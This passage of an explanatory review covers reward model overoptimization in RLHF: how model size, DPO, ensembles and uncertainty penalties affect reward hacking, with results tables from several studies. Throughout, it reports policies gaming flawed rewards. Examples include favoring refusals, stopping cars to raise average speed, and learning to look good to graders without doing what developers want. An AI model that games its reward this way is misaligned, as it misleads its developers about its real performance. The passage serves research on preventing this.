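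Measured in steps, though, Gao and colleagues' larger policy took longer to reach its peak than their smaller one, while Raychev and colleagues found the opposite. The training methods and graders differed, and Raychev and colleagues ran each combination only once. Still, training their 8-billion-parameter policy for as many steps as the 4-billion-parameter one needed to peak would have taken it well past its own peak.

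### Size and the quality of the reward

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues found that larger models exploited a poor reward less often. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to either answer or refuse a request paired with an image. The models were supposed to refuse only risky requests. Fixed rules determined the reward, and a 235-billion-parameter model judged the results.

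One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The table shows the share of responses that the judge classified as exploiting the reward.

| Model size | Form-only reward | Reward with answer check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
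| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models showed less of this behavior, but the form-only reward was still not safe to optimize. Even at 32 billion parameters, the judge rated 54.9 percent of responses as worse than those from before RL. At every size, average quality fell with the form-only reward and rose with the answer check.

The effect of size also depended on the RL algorithm. In a stress test, the team gave a high reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for anything else. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the rate of exploitation fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent with the DAPO algorithm but stayed at 67 to 68 percent with RLOO.

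Yao and colleagues compared models of different sizes without holding KL distance equal. The larger models may have exploited the reward less partly because they had moved less from their starting points. In the 2022 experiment, the larger policy also moved less than the smaller one over the same number of steps.

### When the policy is also the reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* did measure quality against KL distance, but it could not vary the policy alone. The best known of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the Bayesian formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

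r(y) = lambda · log(q(y)/p0(y)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. DPO can therefore fit this implicit reward to preference data by adjusting the policy. The policy and the reward model are the same network, so their sizes can't be varied separately.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven penalty weights. At the same penalty weights, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with one of the methods, IPO.

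This looks like the benefit of a larger reward model. The team also found that response length alone predicted implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. Relying on length is a typical fault of a weak reward model. The result is therefore compatible with the 2022 finding, which was about using a larger policy while keeping the proxy reward model the same.

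### Agents without a human prior

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had found earlier that more capable agents could earn a lower true reward. Their agents were small neural networks that controlled simulated traffic, pandemic restrictions or insulin doses, or played an Atari game. The team wrote nine flawed rewards by hand and varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly past a certain size.

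In one traffic task, the goal was to shorten commutes, but the agent's reward was the average speed of the cars. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed by keeping the highway clear. But the average commute time also rose, because the stopped cars never got through.

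Greater size did not always hurt. In the Atari game, where the true measure was the game's score, one reward favored surviving long while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skillfully and earned both more reward and a higher score.

These agents learned from the reward alone, without first imitating human-written answers. If the Bayesian account is right, this could explain why size had a different effect. Larger language models have better priors, but these agents had no such prior, so making them larger would mainly have made them better at optimizing.

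### Policies that manipulate the proxy

The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found are a reason not to extrapolate from smooth curves. Gao and colleagues also warn about adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, so they did not expect their experiments to capture its effects. A policy that could manipulate the proxy could break the trends they measured, and they advise caution in applying their laws to more powerful systems. Evidence from 2026, including the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), shows that models trained against imperfect graders can learn to look good to them without doing what their developers want.

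## What ensembles of reward models add

A larger reward model is more resistant to overoptimization, but it requires pretraining a larger language model, which is expensive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) proposed a cheaper method, which is to fine-tune several copies of an existing language model into reward models and combine their scores into one reward. If the copies make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates may not be overrated by the rest.

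Using the best single reward model would be simpler than using an ensemble, but validation loss may not identify it. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Under best-of-n, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small and were a poor guide to robustness.

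### Three ways to combine scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

- The mean is the average of the members' scores.
- The worst case is the lowest of the scores.
- The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus lambda times the variance of the scores. Here lambda is the weight on disagreement, not the weight of a KL penalty.

Suppose five reward models score a good answer and a bad answer to the same prompt. All five give the good answer a 1. Four give the bad answer a 0, and the fifth wrongly gives it a 6.

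| Reward | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model alone | 1 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 1.2 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, lambda = 0.5 | 1 | −1.68 |

The mean reduces the error but still ranks the bad answer higher. The other two rules choose the good answer. The worst-case rule works as long as at least one member does not overrate the bad answer, but a single member that scores a good answer too low can cause it to be rejected.

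The uncertainty-weighted score of the bad answer is lower than any member's score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trace this to an assumption behind the rule. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight among the members to lower the average score, at a price of tau for each nat of KL distance from equal weights. The adversary's best attack leaves a reward of

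−tau · log(average of exp(−R/tau)),

where R is a member's score. When tau is very large, this is the mean, and as tau approaches zero it becomes the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2·tau, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with lambda = 1/(2·tau).

The scores in the example are far from normally distributed. A lambda of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of 1, and the exact formula then gives the bad answer a score of 0.22 instead of −1.68. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. Even with normally distributed scores, an estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71 percent.

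The worst-case rule also requires the reward models' scores to share a zero point, which training on score differences does not provide. If one model scored every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the rule would use only that model's scores for that prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

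### Ensembles tested against a gold model

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the 2022 experiment with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion; all were Pythia models. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seed, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. In some runs the team flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

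With single reward models, they qualitatively reproduced the earlier trends. Larger proxies and more data gave better results under best-of-n, and more data also helped under PPO. They used the noisy labels for best-of-n because overoptimization was hard to see without label noise at the values of n they could run.

They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30 percent without label noise and up to about 75 percent with it. Optimizing the ensemble's mean score led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but optimizing the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score never did.

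Those percentages compare average gold scores. The advantage is smaller when the policies are compared prompt by prompt. The next table shows how often, with noisy labels, the policy optimized against an uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat one optimized against a single proxy of the same size.

| Size of each proxy | Win rate, best-of-12,500 | Win rate, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3% | 59.0% |
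| 44 million | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The advantage of ensembles did not shrink as the proxy reward models grew, even when they were nearly as large as the policy, so ensembling added to the benefit of size. Ensembles also helped at every amount of training data tested. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

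The experiment also shows why the mean is the riskier rule when labels are noisy. A policy rewarded by the mean can move toward responses that a few members overrate, as in the example. When PPO optimized the mean, the variance among members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value, compared with a rise of only about 20 percent when it optimized the uncertainty-weighted score.

### The role of the KL penalty

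Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A run of 10,000 steps, more than three times the usual length, stayed stable. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a KL weight of 0.2, and the final policy was significantly worse.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only acts like early stopping, and the single-model result fits this. A strong penalty stops the policy before it has gained much. An ensemble changes the reward. If that moves the gold score's peak to a greater KL distance, a weak penalty may be enough to keep the policy from passing it. Coste and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

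Eisenstein and colleagues question whether early stopping and a KL penalty are equivalent. A policy that reaches a given KL distance partway through training may not be the best policy at that distance, and longer training under a stronger penalty might find a better one. They therefore trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty weight, instead of following one policy as it moved away from its starting point.

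### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, using five random seeds for each size. For each task, they fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, producing 25 reward models of each size. Two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, used human preference data. The third rewarded summaries for factual consistency with their source.

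The 25 reward models typically differed in accuracy on held-out data by about one percentage point or less, but their scores diverged under optimization. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those from other runs gave them 2.35. This suggests that ensemble members from the same pretraining run share some errors and so fail to correct them.

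Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore did better. The table shows win rates for best-of-64 summaries against the initial policy's summaries, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble has five members and averages their scores.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
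| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

These figures also allow a rough comparison between an ensemble and a larger reward model. Five 220-million-parameter models have 1.1 billion parameters in total, yet even with separate pretraining they did worse than a single 770-million-parameter model. Five 770-million-parameter models matched a single 3-billion-parameter model only when each was pretrained separately. When all five started from the same pretrained model, they fell about four points short. This kind of ensemble takes less compute to train and improves on a single reward model of the same size, but it does not match a larger one.

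In RL, separate pretraining helped most where overoptimization was worst. Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 on the assistant task, using the smallest reward models, and scored the resulting policies with the larger reward model. The average score fell from 1.43 to −0.35 when the policy was trained with a single reward model. It fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with a mean ensemble of models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.51 to 1.22 with a mean ensemble of models that had different pretraining seeds.

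### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles with separate pretraining did not fix some failures. On the assistant task, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After RL against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. Summaries rewarded for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contain an error. Policies trained against individual members of the ensembles changed in the same ways.

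No rule for combining scores can correct an error that all members make equally. Let q be a response's true quality, c an error that every member shares, and u an error specific to one member. Each member's score is then q + c + u. The mean and the lowest score both include all of c. The variance does not depend on c, so the uncertainty-weighted rule does not penalize it. If all five models in the earlier example had given the bad answer a 6, every rule would have given it a 6.

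Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error limits the value of extra members. If members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of rho, the mean of k members has the same error variance as the mean of

k / (1 + (k − 1) · rho)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 2. In one of their tests with real reward models, four members were worth about 1.5.

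Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal the error they share either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by raising the assumed quality of a response and lowering every member's error by the same amount. This leaves every score unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the response is better or the shared error is larger. Detecting the shared error requires evidence of quality other than the scores.

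Shared errors become more likely as the policy moves away from responses like those in the reward models' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from their training data. All the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction there.

### Why the two studies disagree

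Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles only reduce it. The results probably differ largely because the two groups measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues judged the policies with the same gold model that had labeled the training comparisons, so their evaluation missed any errors that the gold model shared with the proxies.

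Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem with their T5 judge, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data, and found more overoptimization in the RL runs than they had with the T5 judge. They also checked the policies' answers for specific habits, which may not show up in an average score.

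The label noise may also have favored ensembles. Randomly flipped labels do not consistently reward any feature of a response, so ensemble members may fit them differently. But human labelers can have consistent preferences, such as for longer summaries, and every member can learn the same exaggerated version of them.

This difference in errors could also explain why different rules did best in different studies. Conservative rules help most when one member is badly wrong and the others are not, which is more likely with noisy labels or weak reward models. In the Google experiments, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, but conservative rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. When the members share most of their errors, taking the lowest score discards the information in the other scores and gives little protection.

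A small test by Afrin and Shihab found little difference between rules for combining reward models' scores. Five reward models were used to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the worst case and an uncertainty penalty for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. Only 3 percent of the policy's attempts were correct, so the test could not have detected a modest advantage for any rule.

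### Larger models and tighter budgets

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of five reward models. Each had 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest in the Google study. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Step of peak win rate | Peak win rate |
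|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Worst case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 896 | 47.8% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but barely changed the peak. The mean ensemble was more accurate than the single model on RewardBench (84.8 against 82.9 percent), yet the policy trained against it peaked slightly lower. The members disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese, which were not the focus of their training data. Penalizing disagreement offers little protection if disagreement does not rise on unfamiliar material.

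Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on mathematics problems, with the combined verdicts of several models as its reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

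*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared one reward model with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three smaller ones, sized to keep total capacity about equal. The table shows win rates against human-written responses, judged by a gold model.

| Task and policy | Initial policy | One reward model | Three smaller ones |
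|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

On summaries, splitting the capacity among three models made the policy worse every time. On general instructions, the policy ended below its starting point with the single reward model and stayed about level with the ensemble. The ensemble was a baseline for the team's own method, and four of the six ensemble results come from single runs. Still, like the Google figures, the summary results suggest that one larger reward model is often better than an ensemble of the same total size.

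### Cheaper substitutes

An ensemble has to score each response with several reward models. WARM, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by averaging the models' parameters to merge them into one. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews such methods, merging makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar responses. But as Hahami and colleagues note, it also loses the information in how the models disagree.

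Low-rank ensembles keep their members separate, but the members share one language model and each trains only a small set of additional parameters. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which low-rank ensembles resisted overoptimization better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final layer. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both weight averaging and low-rank ensembles have so far started from a single pretrained model, so they lack the diversity that separate pretraining provides.

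Other methods estimate uncertainty from one reward model. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model to output a mean and a spread for each response, and treated a score as uncertain when its distribution overlapped heavily with those of other responses. When they penalized this uncertainty, the policy's win rate peaked at 54.7 percent at step 960, higher than with any of their ensembles.

Ono and colleagues instead calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse an update, so that training would discourage a response it now encourages, or vice versa. Their method reduces the influence of responses that need only a small change, and reverses the update for those that need the smallest. Each step takes about as long as in ordinary training. The method beat the ensemble in all six settings above, and it raised the win rate for the smallest policy's summaries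 to 60.0 percent. It still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty's weight was only 0.001, the gold score collapsed as it did in ordinary training.
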